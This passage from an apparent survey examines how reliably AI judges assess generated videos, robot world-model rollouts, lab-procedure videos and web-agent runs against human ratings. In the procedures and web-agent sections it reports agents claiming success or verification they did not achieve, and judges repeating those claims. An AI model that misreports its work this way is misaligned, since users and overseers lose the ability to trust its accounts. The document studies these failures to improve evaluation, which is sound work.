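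### What judges see well and what they miss

Judges are better at recognising what a video shows than at assessing the quality of its motion. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was right 57.0% of the time about which video's motion matched the prompt but only 31.8% of the time about which motion looked natural. *Video-Bench* reports a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.72 for whether the requested action takes place and 0.51 for the quality of the motion.

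Models newer than the GPT-4 class still have this weakness. On motion and camera work, the StudioBench judge agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. *Omni-Judge* (2026), which covers video with sound, found that its judge was strong at judging whether content matched the text but weak on video quality and on the synchronisation of sound and picture.

Sparse frames explain some of this. Wang and colleagues gave the judges 12 frames per video in the pairwise test, about one every 0.4 seconds, and found that more frames helped more with changes of light and colour than with aesthetics. But the judge evidently also misses small errors in the frames it receives. GPT-4o was right about body and object structure only 41.0% of the time, even though an error such as a six-fingered hand is visible in a single frame. It did better on flicker, which by definition happens between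 frames.

Judges probably have more trouble with fine detail than with taste. GPT-4o did well on aesthetics in Wang and colleagues' test and in *Video-Bench*, and the low figure in Loupe has another explanation. These results don't show that judges share people's taste when the choice is close, because Wang and colleagues removed the close cases and the seven generators in *Video-Bench* ranged from crude to polished.

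### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

Most of the gap between 50% agreement in early 2025 and 88% in 2026 could come from differences in the tests, though judges probably did improve, as o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests. GPT-4o's results range from 50.2% with four possible answers to 72.8% with three, while the 87.7% in Loupe comes from a choice between two.

The selection of videos matters just as much. In Wang and colleagues' study, people matched the reference 88.0% of the time, even with four options. In WORLDJEN, people agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time. This gap probably reflects the choice of videos more than how careful people were, because Wang and colleagues discarded every pair they found hard to judge, while WORLDJEN kept all 750.

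A majority vote, like an average rating, is usually easier to match than one person's choice. Suppose each person has a 79% chance of picking the better video in any pair, independently of the others. Two such people would agree on 67% of pairs, about the same as in WORLDJEN, but one of them would agree with the majority vote of five others on 75%. A judge exactly as good as a person would therefore score eight percentage points higher when compared with that majority than with an individual.

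Finally, each figure measures a model together with its instructions. When Wang and colleagues removed the description of the aspect from the prompt and left only the question, InternVL-2.5-78B's agreement with people generally fell, most of all on aspects such as body structure and quality over time. The difference between plain GPT-4o and the full procedure in *Video-Bench* is larger than some differences between models. A benchmark that uses the same judge with a shorter prompt may therefore not get the same agreement.

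### Does high agreement justify using the judge?

Benchmark makers usually cite such figures to justify relying on their judge. He et al. say the 85% result demonstrates that o3 is a reliable evaluator. Zeng et al. are more careful and endorse Gemini 3.1 Pro only for "this evaluation protocol".

A reasonable argument for this practice is that the judge only has to be better than the automatic scores it replaces, and it often is. In *Video-Bench*, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.73 for image quality and 0.70 for aesthetics, compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for older metrics. Checking a judge more thoroughly also takes a lot of work. The human comparisons for VBench-2.0, which covered only four generators, took 18 annotators 284 hours.

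But the samples are often too small to support the claims. Zeng and colleagues describe their judge's agreement with people as consistent across seven categories of prompt, ranging from 85.7% to 88.9%. Each category contains only 42 to 45 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the study could easily have missed a category in which the judge was noticeably worse.

Researchers who validate a judge also tend to choose it, sometimes using the same data for both. He et al. tried nine models on their 813 questions, picked the best and reported its score on those questions. *Video-Bench* compared three dated versions of GPT-4o on 30 prompts per dimension and used the one that agreed best with people. Its average correlation was 0.68, against 0.62 for each of the other two. Both choices are sensible, but a model chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new data.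 Testing it on a separate set of videos, held back until the choice was final, would have shown how much worse.

*Video-Bench* says that where its judge and people disagree, the judge is consistently more objective and accurate. This may be true of some videos, since people sometimes overlook a mismatch with the prompt when a video is attractive. But if we assumed this about every disagreement, comparing the judge with people couldn't validate it, because no result could show that the judge was wrong.

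The validation videos also become outdated. The generators that people rated for *Video-Bench* include LaVie and Show-1, whose faults are often easy to see. Newer generators added to a leaderboard are likely to produce videos closer to one another in quality, and their remaining faults are more likely to be in motion and fine detail. Judges do worse on close pairs, as in VibeVideoBench, so an agreement rate measured on older generators will probably overstate agreement on newer ones. The benchmark's makers won't know by how much until people have rated some of the new videos.

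## Can judges tell whether a simulated physical outcome is possible and successful?

Robotics researchers now use video models as simulators. Testing a policy, the program that chooses a robot's next movement, takes hardware and staff time, and a general-purpose robot needs tests in many different settings. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes running the policy inside a world model instead, in this case a video model that predicts what the camera would see after each of the robot's actions.

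The policy first receives a picture and an instruction and chooses an action. The world model generates the next frames, the policy responds to those, and so on until the attempt is over. A judge then looks at the rollout and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy's estimated success rate is the average verdict:

estimated success rate = (sum of the verdicts) / (number of rollouts).

Nothing else in this procedure checks whether the robot did the task, so each of the judge's errors adds a false success or a false failure to the estimate. These errors can lead a team to drop a good policy or to run a bad one on a real robot, where it may break something or hurt someone. Errors matter even more when researchers train on the judge's scores. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), the policy learns from a reward of 0 or 1 assigned by GPT-4o, so a movement that GPT-4o wrongly scores as a success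 gets the same reward as one that works.

### GPT-4o as the judge inside a world model

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced a method now called WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, with GPT-4o as the judge. They first tested GPT-4o on recordings with known outcomes, some from the conventional simulator LIBERO and some from real robots. GPT-4o correctly labelled 95% of the successful simulator runs and 81% of the successful real ones, and it rarely labelled a failure as a success.

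They then ran a policy called OpenVLA both in LIBERO, which registers success automatically, and in their world model. They also tested versions of the policy with random noise added to its movements.

| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Estimate from world model and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
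| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The estimates are too low for the normal policy and too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the order is still right, which is true within each group but not when the two groups are combined. Averaged over LIBERO's four sets of tasks, the normal policy succeeds about 67% of the time, but the estimate is 42%. With slight noise, it succeeds 9% of the time, but the estimate is 50%. The margins of error are wide, but these estimates would have given a team no reason to choose the normal policy over the noisy one.

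GPT-4o may not have caused this. The world model was trained partly on OpenVLA's own runs, and the noisy movements were unlike those. Quevedo and colleagues think this mismatch is why it tended to generate successes that would not have happened. A judge can describe such a video correctly and still be wrong about what the robot would have done.

*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) has figures that help separate the judge's errors from the world model's. GPT-5.4 judged whether the task had succeeded from 12 frames of each of 256 clips. It matched the simulator's record 81.6% of the time on the simulator's own video, and 64.5% and 66.4% of the time on two world models' videos of the same attempts. If GPT-5.4 judges generated video as accurately as simulator video, and its errors are unrelated to the world model's, then the better world model showed the right outcome in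 about 76% of clips and the wrong one in about 24%, because 0.76 × 0.816 + 0.24 × 0.184 is about 0.664. The judge would be wrong about 18% of the time. Generated video is probably harder to judge, though, so the judge's share of the errors may well be larger.

The choice of world model can determine whether the judge ranks policies correctly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o, and compares the estimates for three policies on 17 tasks with their success rates on a real robot. When the world models had only two processing steps to generate video, two of them preserved the real ranking of the policies. Others, which were trained differently, did not, even with the same judge and prompt. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, adds that agreement with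 real rankings also depends on which policies researchers test. A new policy may reach situations that the world model handles badly, or may exploit one of its flaws.

Researchers disagree about how a judge should treat such flaws. The *World-Gymnast* prompt tells GPT-4o that the video may contain artefacts because a model generated it. This is sensible for a flicker, but it could also lead GPT-4o to excuse a bottle that jumps to its goal. In *WorldArena* (2026), the judge gets five frames of the generated video and five of a real recording, and mainly compares the final ones, so it would probably also pass a bottle that jumped. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) is much stricter. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro all 81 frames and lists three faults to penalise: the robot comes close to the object without touching it, the object keeps moving towards the goal after the robot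 has withdrawn, and the goal state appears after a sudden jump. Gemini must also state what caused the outcome before judging whether the task succeeded.

### RoboJudge-Bench

Researchers can estimate how much of the error comes from the judge by comparing how judges and people rate the same videos, regardless of what a real robot would have done. Ma and colleagues did this with RoboJudge-Bench, their set of 800 videos, which people scored from 1 to 5 for physical realism and, separately, for following the instruction. Ten video generators made the videos, which show robot grippers (58%), robot hands (15%) or human hands (27%) handling objects.

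Ma and colleagues tested 29 existing judges: ten closed commercial models, seven general open-weight models, seven models specialised in robotics and five built to score video. The commercial models are all newer than the GPT-4 class. The table shows some of the results, along with those for RoboJudge-9B, a small judge that Ma and colleagues trained. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score, so lower is better.

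| Judge | Physics: correlation | Physics: squared error | Instruction: correlation | Instruction: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.645 | 0.81 | 0.775 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 1.95 | 0.709 | 0.92 |
| Seed-2.1-Lite | 0.590 | 0.94 | 0.694 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 1.28 | 0.655 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.499 | 1.16 | 0.722 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 1.36 | 0.733 | 0.79 |
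| PhyJudge-9B | 0.417 | 1.43 | 0.585 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.179 | 2.64 | 0.357 | 2.44 |
| Always answering 3 | none | 1.35 | none | 1.63 |

The last row, the error from answering 3 for every video, is not in the paper, but it can be calculated by subtracting exactly 2 from the published error for random guessing. GPT-5.5's scores for physical realism were no closer to the human scores than a 3 for every video would have been. Of the ten commercial models, only GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Seed-2.1-Lite did better than that.

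Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best physics correlation of the 29, but it scored 65.5% of the videos lower than people did. Rescaling its scores to best fit the human ones would reduce its squared error from 1.95 to about 0.85, close to RoboJudge-9B's. A team could therefore use Gemini's scores as they are to pick the best ten of a hundred rollouts, but it would throw away many good ones if it kept only those scoring 4 or more.

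Of the 28 existing judges with both scores, 21 agreed with people more closely on instructions than on physics. An instruction names the object and goal to check, whereas a physical error can appear anywhere in the picture and isn't described beforehand. The seven robotics models did especially badly on physics, with correlations of 0.26 or less. Training them to reason about robots evidently doesn't teach them to spot faults in generated video.

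People also found the scoring difficult. Two annotators gave exactly the same score 32.8% of the time in the first practice round and 52.9% by the fourth. GPT-5.5 matched the final human score on 33.4% of videos for physics and 48.1% for instructions. On physics, it matched that score about as often as annotators matched each other in the first practice round.

Judges missed some large errors. GPT-5.5 overlooked duplicated stickers and extra hands. MiMo-Embodied-7B, one of the robotics models, overlooked a cloth that abruptly changed shape and hands or grippers that vanished. VideoScore2, which was built to score generated video, reported a false success, as Qwen3-VL-32B did for the bottle beside the pad. It judged the task complete although the refrigerator door stayed closed.

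More frames did not help GPT-5.5 detect such errors. Its physics correlation stayed between 0.483 and 0.489 from two to eight frames per second, and its overall correlation also hardly changed. The overall correlation of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, rose from 0.363 at two frames per second to 0.401 at four, but did not improve beyond that. The test is weak evidence about very brief events, though, because the usual limit of 32 frames may have applied. If it did, a six-second video at the highest setting had only about five frames per second.

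### Small judges trained on human ratings

RoboJudge-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ma and colleagues trained on 12,351 videos, each scored for physics and instruction following. Three commercial models proposed most of the scores, and annotators corrected them. Training raised the model's overall correlation with human scores from 0.401 to 0.719, compared with 0.630 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best existing judge. RoboJudge-9B has a small but statistically clear lead over GPT-5.5 on instruction following. It also scored higher than Gemini on physics, but that difference could be due to chance because its 95% interval, from −0.011 to 0.078, includes zero.

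The comparison also favours RoboJudge-9B because its training data and the test used the same annotators and rubric. The training data also included videos from all ten generators in the test set, although these began from different starting clips. On VideoPhy2, a benchmark of general physical common sense, RoboJudge-9B's physics correlation was only 0.346, though that is nearly twice the untrained model's 0.179. On Physion-Eval, another outside test, it scored 0.093 on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It seems to have learned more about how these annotators rate these kinds of videos than about physics in general.

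*WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar comparison for GPT-4o. It contains 67,000 human labels on videos from 14 generators, covering seven areas, including robotics, driving and human activities. People rated how closely each video followed its instruction, answered two questions about picture quality and smoothness ("common sense"), and checked for violations of five physical laws, such as objects floating or passing through each other. Li and colleagues then trained a very small judge, with 2 billion parameters, and compared its errors with those of GPT-4o.

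| Judge | Instruction errors | Common-sense errors | Physics errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 29.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 29.7% | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning first | 29.3% | 19.5% | 28.3% |
| Trained judge, direct answer | 21.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| Trained judge, reasoning first | 32.3% | 16.4% | 29.7% |

Li and colleagues report that the trained judge outperformed GPT-4o by 9.9% overall. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering made it better on common sense but much worse on physics, where it was barely better than chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro's physics errors hardly changed when it reasoned first, so not all judges have this problem.

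Neither judge's physics result is as good as it looks. Across the 14 generators, people found no violation in about 83% of the physics checks. If the test videos were typical, a judge that always answered "no violation" would have been wrong only about 17% of the time, a lower error rate than any judge in the table, even though it would have missed every violation. An error rate of 24% could therefore include many missed violations or many false alarms.

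Averages over many videos look far better here, as they did for ordinary generated video. The trained judge's average scores ranked the 14 generators in almost the same order as human ratings did, with two pairs of neighbours swapped, and the largest difference from the human average was 6.8%. However, most of those videos had been in the judge's training data, because Li and colleagues trained it on the output of 12 generators for each prompt and held back only two.

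### Why H2R-Bench reports closer agreement

Rong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *H2R-Bench*, report much higher agreement than Ma and colleagues. In their benchmark, a video generator receives a video of a person doing a task, or frames from it, and must produce a video of a robot doing the same task. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.4 each score the result on four metrics, and the benchmark averages their scores. Three people scored 660 of the videos on the same metrics. The correlation between the judges' average and the human scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on the individual metrics and was 0.93 when the four were combined.

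Part of the difference comes from averaging three judges. If r is the typical correlation between two judges, and their scores are about equally spread out, a single judge should correlate with people at roughly

(correlation of the average) × √((1 + 2r) / 3).

Rong and colleagues publish the correlations between judges, so the single-judge figure can be estimated.

| Metric | Average of three judges, with people | Typical correlation between two judges | Estimate for one judge, with people |
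|---|---|---|---|
| Task reaches its goal | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Required actions take place | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Robot makes the right contact | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Right kind of robot | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

A single judge would score about 0.69 on whether the task reaches its goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.73 on the closest question in RoboJudge-Bench, which is whether the video carries out the instruction. The two benchmarks therefore give fairly similar estimates of how reliably a judge can recognise success. Their results differ mainly because their other questions are different.

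RoboJudge-Bench has the judge give a general verdict on physics, whereas H2R-Bench's metrics check items listed in advance, so a duplicated sticker in the background probably wouldn't lower a video's score. For each task, Qwen3.7-Plus drafted the final state, the necessary actions and the points of contact from the human video, and people corrected the draft. To assess contact, the judge also sees 25 frames of the original video next to 25 of the generated one.

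Evidence from text simulations also suggests that a reference makes judging easier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests language models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, and its judges compare each prediction with the real response. Three judges from different companies ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The paper attributes this agreement to the reference but doesn't include the same comparison without one. Agreement among the judges also doesn't show that they would agree with people.

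The videos in H2R-Bench also differ in obvious ways. Several generators left the human hands in the picture, which scores zero on the metric for whether the video shows the right kind of robot. Average scores on that metric range from 0.00 for Wan2.2 to 0.91 for Seedance 2.0. Such extreme cases raise the correlation, because a human hand is easy to tell from a metal one.

The raters probably contribute as well, because in H2R-Bench the people and the judges worked from the same detailed criteria. If the criteria omit something important, both will ignore it and still agree. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures visible evidence, not whether a real robot could perform the movement. The high agreement is a good reason to use written checks for task success, but it doesn't show that judges can find physical errors that nobody has listed.

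### Should each judge have its own criteria?

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, argue that poor agreement on physics comes partly from the criteria. Benchmarks usually give every judge the same criteria, which assumes that all judges can perceive the same things. If a model can't tell when a liquid is behaving wrongly, its score for liquids is mostly noise. Cao and colleagues therefore propose JudgeFit, a procedure for fitting the criteria to the judge.

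The judge first watches 200 videos that people have rated for physical common sense and describes any errors it notices in its own words. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts these descriptions into a short list of criteria, usually about four. The judge then scores every video on each criterion, and a regression estimates how well the scores predict the human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro sees the results and proposes changes. It can drop a criterion that is unrelated to the ratings, merge two that always move together, reword an unstable one, or add one for errors that the list misses. JudgeFit keeps a change only if it raises

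J = ρ_all + (ρ_all − ρ_mean),

where ρ_all is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the prediction from all the criteria, and ρ_mean is the same for a prediction from their simple average. The term in brackets is there to prevent a list from succeeding just because every criterion reflects the same general impression of quality.

Cao and colleagues tried this on 16 judges from eight model families, none of them GPT models, and tested the results on 100 other videos. The average correlation with people's judgments rose from 0.239 with a fixed list of four areas of physics to 0.315 with fitted criteria. Every judge improved, though MiMo-v2.5 gained only 0.012. Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode had the second-largest gain, from 0.346 to 0.484, and ended with the highest correlation.

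These results only partly support the argument. With 100 test videos, the margin of error on a single correlation is about 0.2, so many of the individual gains could be luck. All 16 judges improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all scored the same videos. The fixed list was also unrefined. One list refined on the same 200 videos and given to every judge might have done nearly as well, especially since the fitted lists overlap a great deal, with momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appearing in 15 of them. The average correlation is also low, at 0.315, even after fitting.

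The procedure is affordable. The whole study cost about $1,500 in fees for commercial models, plus some computing time, and used the same 200 human ratings for all 16 judges. Comparability is a bigger problem than expense. The regression can convert every judge's scores to the human scale of 1 to 5, but a 3 from one judge may reflect collisions and gravity while a 3 from another reflects how materials bend. The procedure can also hide a judge's blind spots, because it removes any criterion that the judge can't score reliably. Only two of the 16 judges' lists mention buoyancy, so the other 14 have no criterion that refers specifically to a mistake such as steel bolts floating on water.

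## Can judges tell whether a procedure was carried out correctly?

A procedure is a series of steps that must be done in a certain order, with the right objects, to reach a certain end state. In one of Fu and colleagues' laboratory tasks, a worker opens the lid of a rack, draws up liquid with a pipette, picks up a small tube, flips open its cap and dispenses the liquid into it. If the cap stays shut in a generated video, the procedure has failed.

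Procedures are harder to judge than appearance because one mistake about a necessary step can reverse the verdict on the whole procedure. By contrast, a judge that misses one of ten small visual flaws can still give a roughly correct score for appearance. If a judge is right about each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten steps of a procedure correctly about 60% of the time.

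Small disagreements about individual steps can lead to very different overall scores. Diao and colleagues' three judge panels agreed with each other on 91% to 95% of single rubric checks. Yet the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5.5 failed no core check was 93.3% with the Flash panel, 83.7% with the Argon panel and 51.9% with the Sol panel.

An output can also include a claim that a step was completed without showing the step, and such claims are poor evidence. For example, a caption can describe a result that never appears on screen, and an agent can report a purchase when the item is still in the cart. Diao and colleagues automatically checked properties such as length and resolution, and fourteen of GPT-6 Astra's playable videos failed. In ten of those cases, the agent still stated in its final report that it had verified its work.

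### Generated videos of laboratory work

In Fu and colleagues' checklists, a single transfer of liquid may need separate questions about whether the pipette touches the source, draws up liquid, moves to the target, touches it and dispenses. Each essential requirement about the order of steps also gets its own question. DeepSeek-v4-flash drafts the questions from the written instruction alone, and experts who also have a recording of the real procedure correct them. The checklists average 13 questions for a single experimental step and 19 for a longer task.

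Each question counts as critical, standard or supplementary, with a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0.25. If V is the total weight of the questions that a video fails on one dimension, such as actions, its score on that dimension is

S = 1 / (1 + V).

One critical miss therefore halves the score for actions. The benchmark also halves the video's total score, so an otherwise perfect video ends up with about 42 points out of 100.

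Four of the researchers answered the same questions as the judge about every video from eight generators, without knowing which generator had made it. Two raters gave the same answer 80.7% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.57. People evidently find even these narrow questions hard. Experts then settled the disagreements. Fu and colleagues singled out some cases for extra review, including transparent objects, brief contacts and the handling of liquids, all of which are common in a laboratory.

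The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people 72.9% of the time about which of two generators did better on a task. That is almost the same as the figures for VibeVideoBench and StudioBench, but it excludes ties and the 65 tasks, out of 204, on which either the judge or the people gave all eight generators the same score. It also can't be compared with the raters' 80.7%, which is for single questions.

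As in other benchmarks, the judge looks much better on averages. Its overall scores for the eight generators have a 0.98 correlation with people's scores, and both rank the same three generators highest, in the same order. But the judge was far too lenient with the weaker generators. In the table, completion is the average credit, out of 100, for meeting the critical requirements of the 103 longer tasks.

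| Generator | Overall, judge | Overall, people | Completion, judge | Completion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| Wan 3.0 | 44.4 | 37.3 | 52.9 | 39.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | 25.9 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 22.8 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 5.3 |
| LTX 2.3 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 25.2 | 0.9 |
| LingBot Video | 19.5 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 3.8 |
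| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.4 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 1.4 |

The judge gave the video generator LTX 2.3 credit equivalent to 26 complete procedures out of 103, while people gave it credit for about one. On the longer tasks, the judge ranked LTX 2.3 fourth and people ranked it last. The rank correlation between the judge and people on those tasks was only 0.52. A laboratory that used the judge to choose which LTX videos to show its trainees would show them many incorrect procedures.

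Missed steps explain only part of this leniency. On the longer tasks, the judge gave LTX 2.3 a score of 83.0 for keeping objects consistent, while people gave it 40.9, evidently because they noticed many more objects changing shape, merging or vanishing. For MiniMax H3, whose objects are much more stable, the judge gave 95.6 and people gave 94.6. Random errors are unlikely to produce this pattern, because they would also make the judge fail checks that a video had passed. The judge seems to err towards "yes" when a video is poor.

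Sampling more frames did not correct this. Scores on other benchmarks hardly depend on the frame rate, but here GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 30.7 at four and 35.2 at eight, while the human average was about 21. Extra frames probably give the judge more chances to find something that looks like the required step. The average at two frames per second is closest to the human average only because the judge's errors on different video models offset each other. At that rate, it gave Wan 3.0 a score of 24.9, compared with 37.3 from people, and LTX 2.3 a score of 21.1, compared with 3.0 from people.

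Gemini 3.7 Flash, a different judge, made different mistakes. Its average score barely changed with the frame rate, but it ranked Wan 3.0 first, with a score of 60.1, whereas people ranked it third. Both judges ranked the same three generators highest, so the benchmark can separate strong generators from weak ones. It is much less reliable for deciding which of the top three is best or whether a particular video is safe to learn from.

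### Why a written answer makes judging easier

GPT-4 did far better on a task that sounds similar. *AutoEval-Video* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had models answer 327 open-ended questions about short videos and used GPT-4 to decide whether each answer was correct. Some questions ask for a series of steps. One asks how to install a processor on a motherboard as the video demonstrates, and the sample answer has four steps, from lifting a metal arm beside the socket to lowering it again.

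GPT-4 judged the answers using written rules, without seeing the videos. For each question, annotators wrote about 300 words of rules that described the video, listed the key points of a correct answer and explained how to handle doubtful cases. A second team then tried to write answers that GPT-4 would misjudge, and the annotators revised the rules until that team could find no more such answers, which took three rounds on average. Chen and colleagues tested the revised rules on 200 answers that three human experts had also assessed, and separately on 50 answers from GPT-4V.

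| Evaluator | Correct verdicts, mixed answers | Correct verdicts, GPT-4V's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with revised rules for each question | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 with the first draft of those rules | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 with one general prompt | 87.0% | 69.5% |
| One person | 97.5% | 94.9% |

The general prompt's 69.5% is worse than it looks. GPT-4V answered at most a third of the benchmark's questions correctly, so marking every answer wrong would have been correct about two-thirds of the time or more. GPT-4V's mistakes were also harder to spot than those of weaker models, which often described things that weren't in the video. A general prompt may therefore become less reliable as the systems under test improve, even if the judge stays the same, a problem the revised rules didn't have.

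The rules helped so much because people had already watched what happened, so GPT-4 only had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing. *Gestura* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a gesture dataset that allows the same kind of comparison. Its annotations describe each hand movement, its meaning and the person's intention. If the annotation says "beckon" and a system answers "calling someone over", a judge can accept the answer without knowing anything about hand movements.

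Nobody can write such a description of a generated video in advance, because the video doesn't exist yet. A checklist can specify what to look for, but the judge still has to watch the video to see whether it is there, which it does badly. GPT-4's 97% result in 2023 is therefore no reason to expect similar accuracy from a judge of generated procedures.

The two approaches also differ in how much human work each new model adds. Chen and colleagues spent an average of $28 on each question, or about $9,000 in total, and could then use the rules for any number of models. To give a judge the same help with laboratory videos, people would have to describe all 1,632 videos from the eight generators, and another 204 for every new generator. That might be as much work as judging the videos themselves.

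### Runs of web agents

Agents that use websites also follow procedures, such as finding a product, setting a filter and paying. A judge typically receives the agent's actions, one or more screenshots, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. The steps are easier to follow than in a generated video because the log records every click. The main difficulty is deciding whether the clicks achieved what the user asked for.

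*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four agents. Six experts labelled the runs, and on a subset labelled by two of them, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The main measure was precision, the share of runs a judge called successful that had in fact succeeded. No judge did better than GPT-4o, whose precision was 69.8%, meaning that about three in ten of the runs it called successful had failed.

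Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. When successes are rare, even a few wrongly accepted failures make up a large share of the runs that a judge accepts. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on a set of basic office tasks and 63.0% on a harder set that combined several of them. Some of this drop is probably because the harder tasks were also harder to judge, but the agents also succeeded at them less often.

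Many of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then said that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

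A test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge suggests that it made little use of the page itself. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 62.1% with both the screenshot and a text version of the page's structure, and 60.7% with no view of the page. It was also almost useless for detecting harmful side effects, such as purchases the user hadn't asked for. Experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs it flagged for them.

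These errors can change a ranking. On the WebArena benchmark, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, so it overrated both agents and reversed their order.

Fixed rules miss more successful runs than the GPT-4o judge does. Benchmarks such as WebArena normally use a program to check for a particular answer or page. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes that these programs reported, but the programs recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One program rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because its rule accepted only the park's name. The GPT-4o judge recognised 83.1% of successful runs, but the experts disagreed with a larger share of the successes it reported.

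A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how it receives the evidence. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on 300 tasks on live websites and had at least two people label every run. In their procedure, WebJudge, the judge lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the most relevant ones. It then uses the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It does not rely on the agent's final answer, which the researchers found was often false.

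With this procedure, GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.6% of runs. It reached 79.4% with a method that uses only the final screenshot, and 73.9% with one that uses all the screenshots and the agent's final answer. A method that depends on the agent's written reasoning reached 66.9% on the three agents it could assess. Those agents failed about 70% of the time, so a judge that called all their runs failures would have agreed with people more often.

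With GPT-4o, WebJudge still overestimated agents' success rates. It gave OpenAI's Operator agent a success rate of 71.8%, while people gave it 61.3%. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini raised agreement with people to 85.7% and reduced the average error in an agent's success rate from 7.8 to 3.8 percentage points. *StructAgent* (2026) uses a similar procedure with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86.0%). The margin of error for 150 runs is nearly six points either way, so this result is not clear evidence of progress since 2025, but it suggests that this kind of judging no longer requires a closed model.

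The Qwen judge made 7 false-success and 14 false-failure errors. *StructAgent* presents this caution as an advantage because false successes would inflate the reported results. That is a good argument when a team wants to avoid exaggerating its own agent's abilities, but a strict judge can also badly underestimate an agent. When Xue and colleagues applied WebJudge with o4-mini to the *AgentRewardBench* runs, its precision was 82.0%, well above GPT-4o's, but it put the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, compared with the experts' 55.1%.

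### Rules of evidence

Benchmark makers try to prevent such errors with rules about what counts as evidence. Diao and colleagues require every rubric check to quote the task sentence it enforces. This mainly protects the system under test, because the most common defect they found when reviewing their rubrics was a check that demanded more than the task did. A judge that follows such a check correctly will still give the wrong verdict.

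The judge must also say when in the video it found its evidence. For the Super Mario task, for example, one judge listed the times when a jump sound accompanied Mario's jumps. A person can verify a few of these times in a minute, which is much faster than watching the whole video and going through 59 checks.

In a separate test, Diao and colleagues check the evidence more systematically. Gemini 4 Argon watches a generated lesson and answers multiple-choice questions about its subject, and for each answer it must give a time and quote the video's words. The test compares the quotation with a transcript of the narration or with the frames, and if they don't match, the question counts as not covered. Only 2 of 3,425 answers were wrong, but a strong model probably knows much of the material already. Without this check, a video could get credit for what the judge knew before watching.

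A third rule allows the judge to answer "unknown". Suppose a caption must stay on screen for at least three seconds, and a judge that receives four frames per second sees it in every frame from 10.0 to 12.75 seconds. It was visible for at least 2.75 seconds and less than 3.25, so the judge cannot tell whether the caption met the requirement. Diao and colleagues tell the judge to answer "unknown" in such cases, but not to use that answer to excuse an omission it can confirm.

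In VibeVideoBench, an unknown check doesn't lower the pass rate, whereas Fu and colleagues' benchmark counts an unjudgeable core question as a miss. If a hand hides the moment when a pipette enters a tube, the second rule may halve the video's score, while the first doesn't lower it. The stricter rule makes sense for instructional videos because viewers can't learn a step they can't see. It is less fair when the step is visible in the video but falls between the frames given to the judge.

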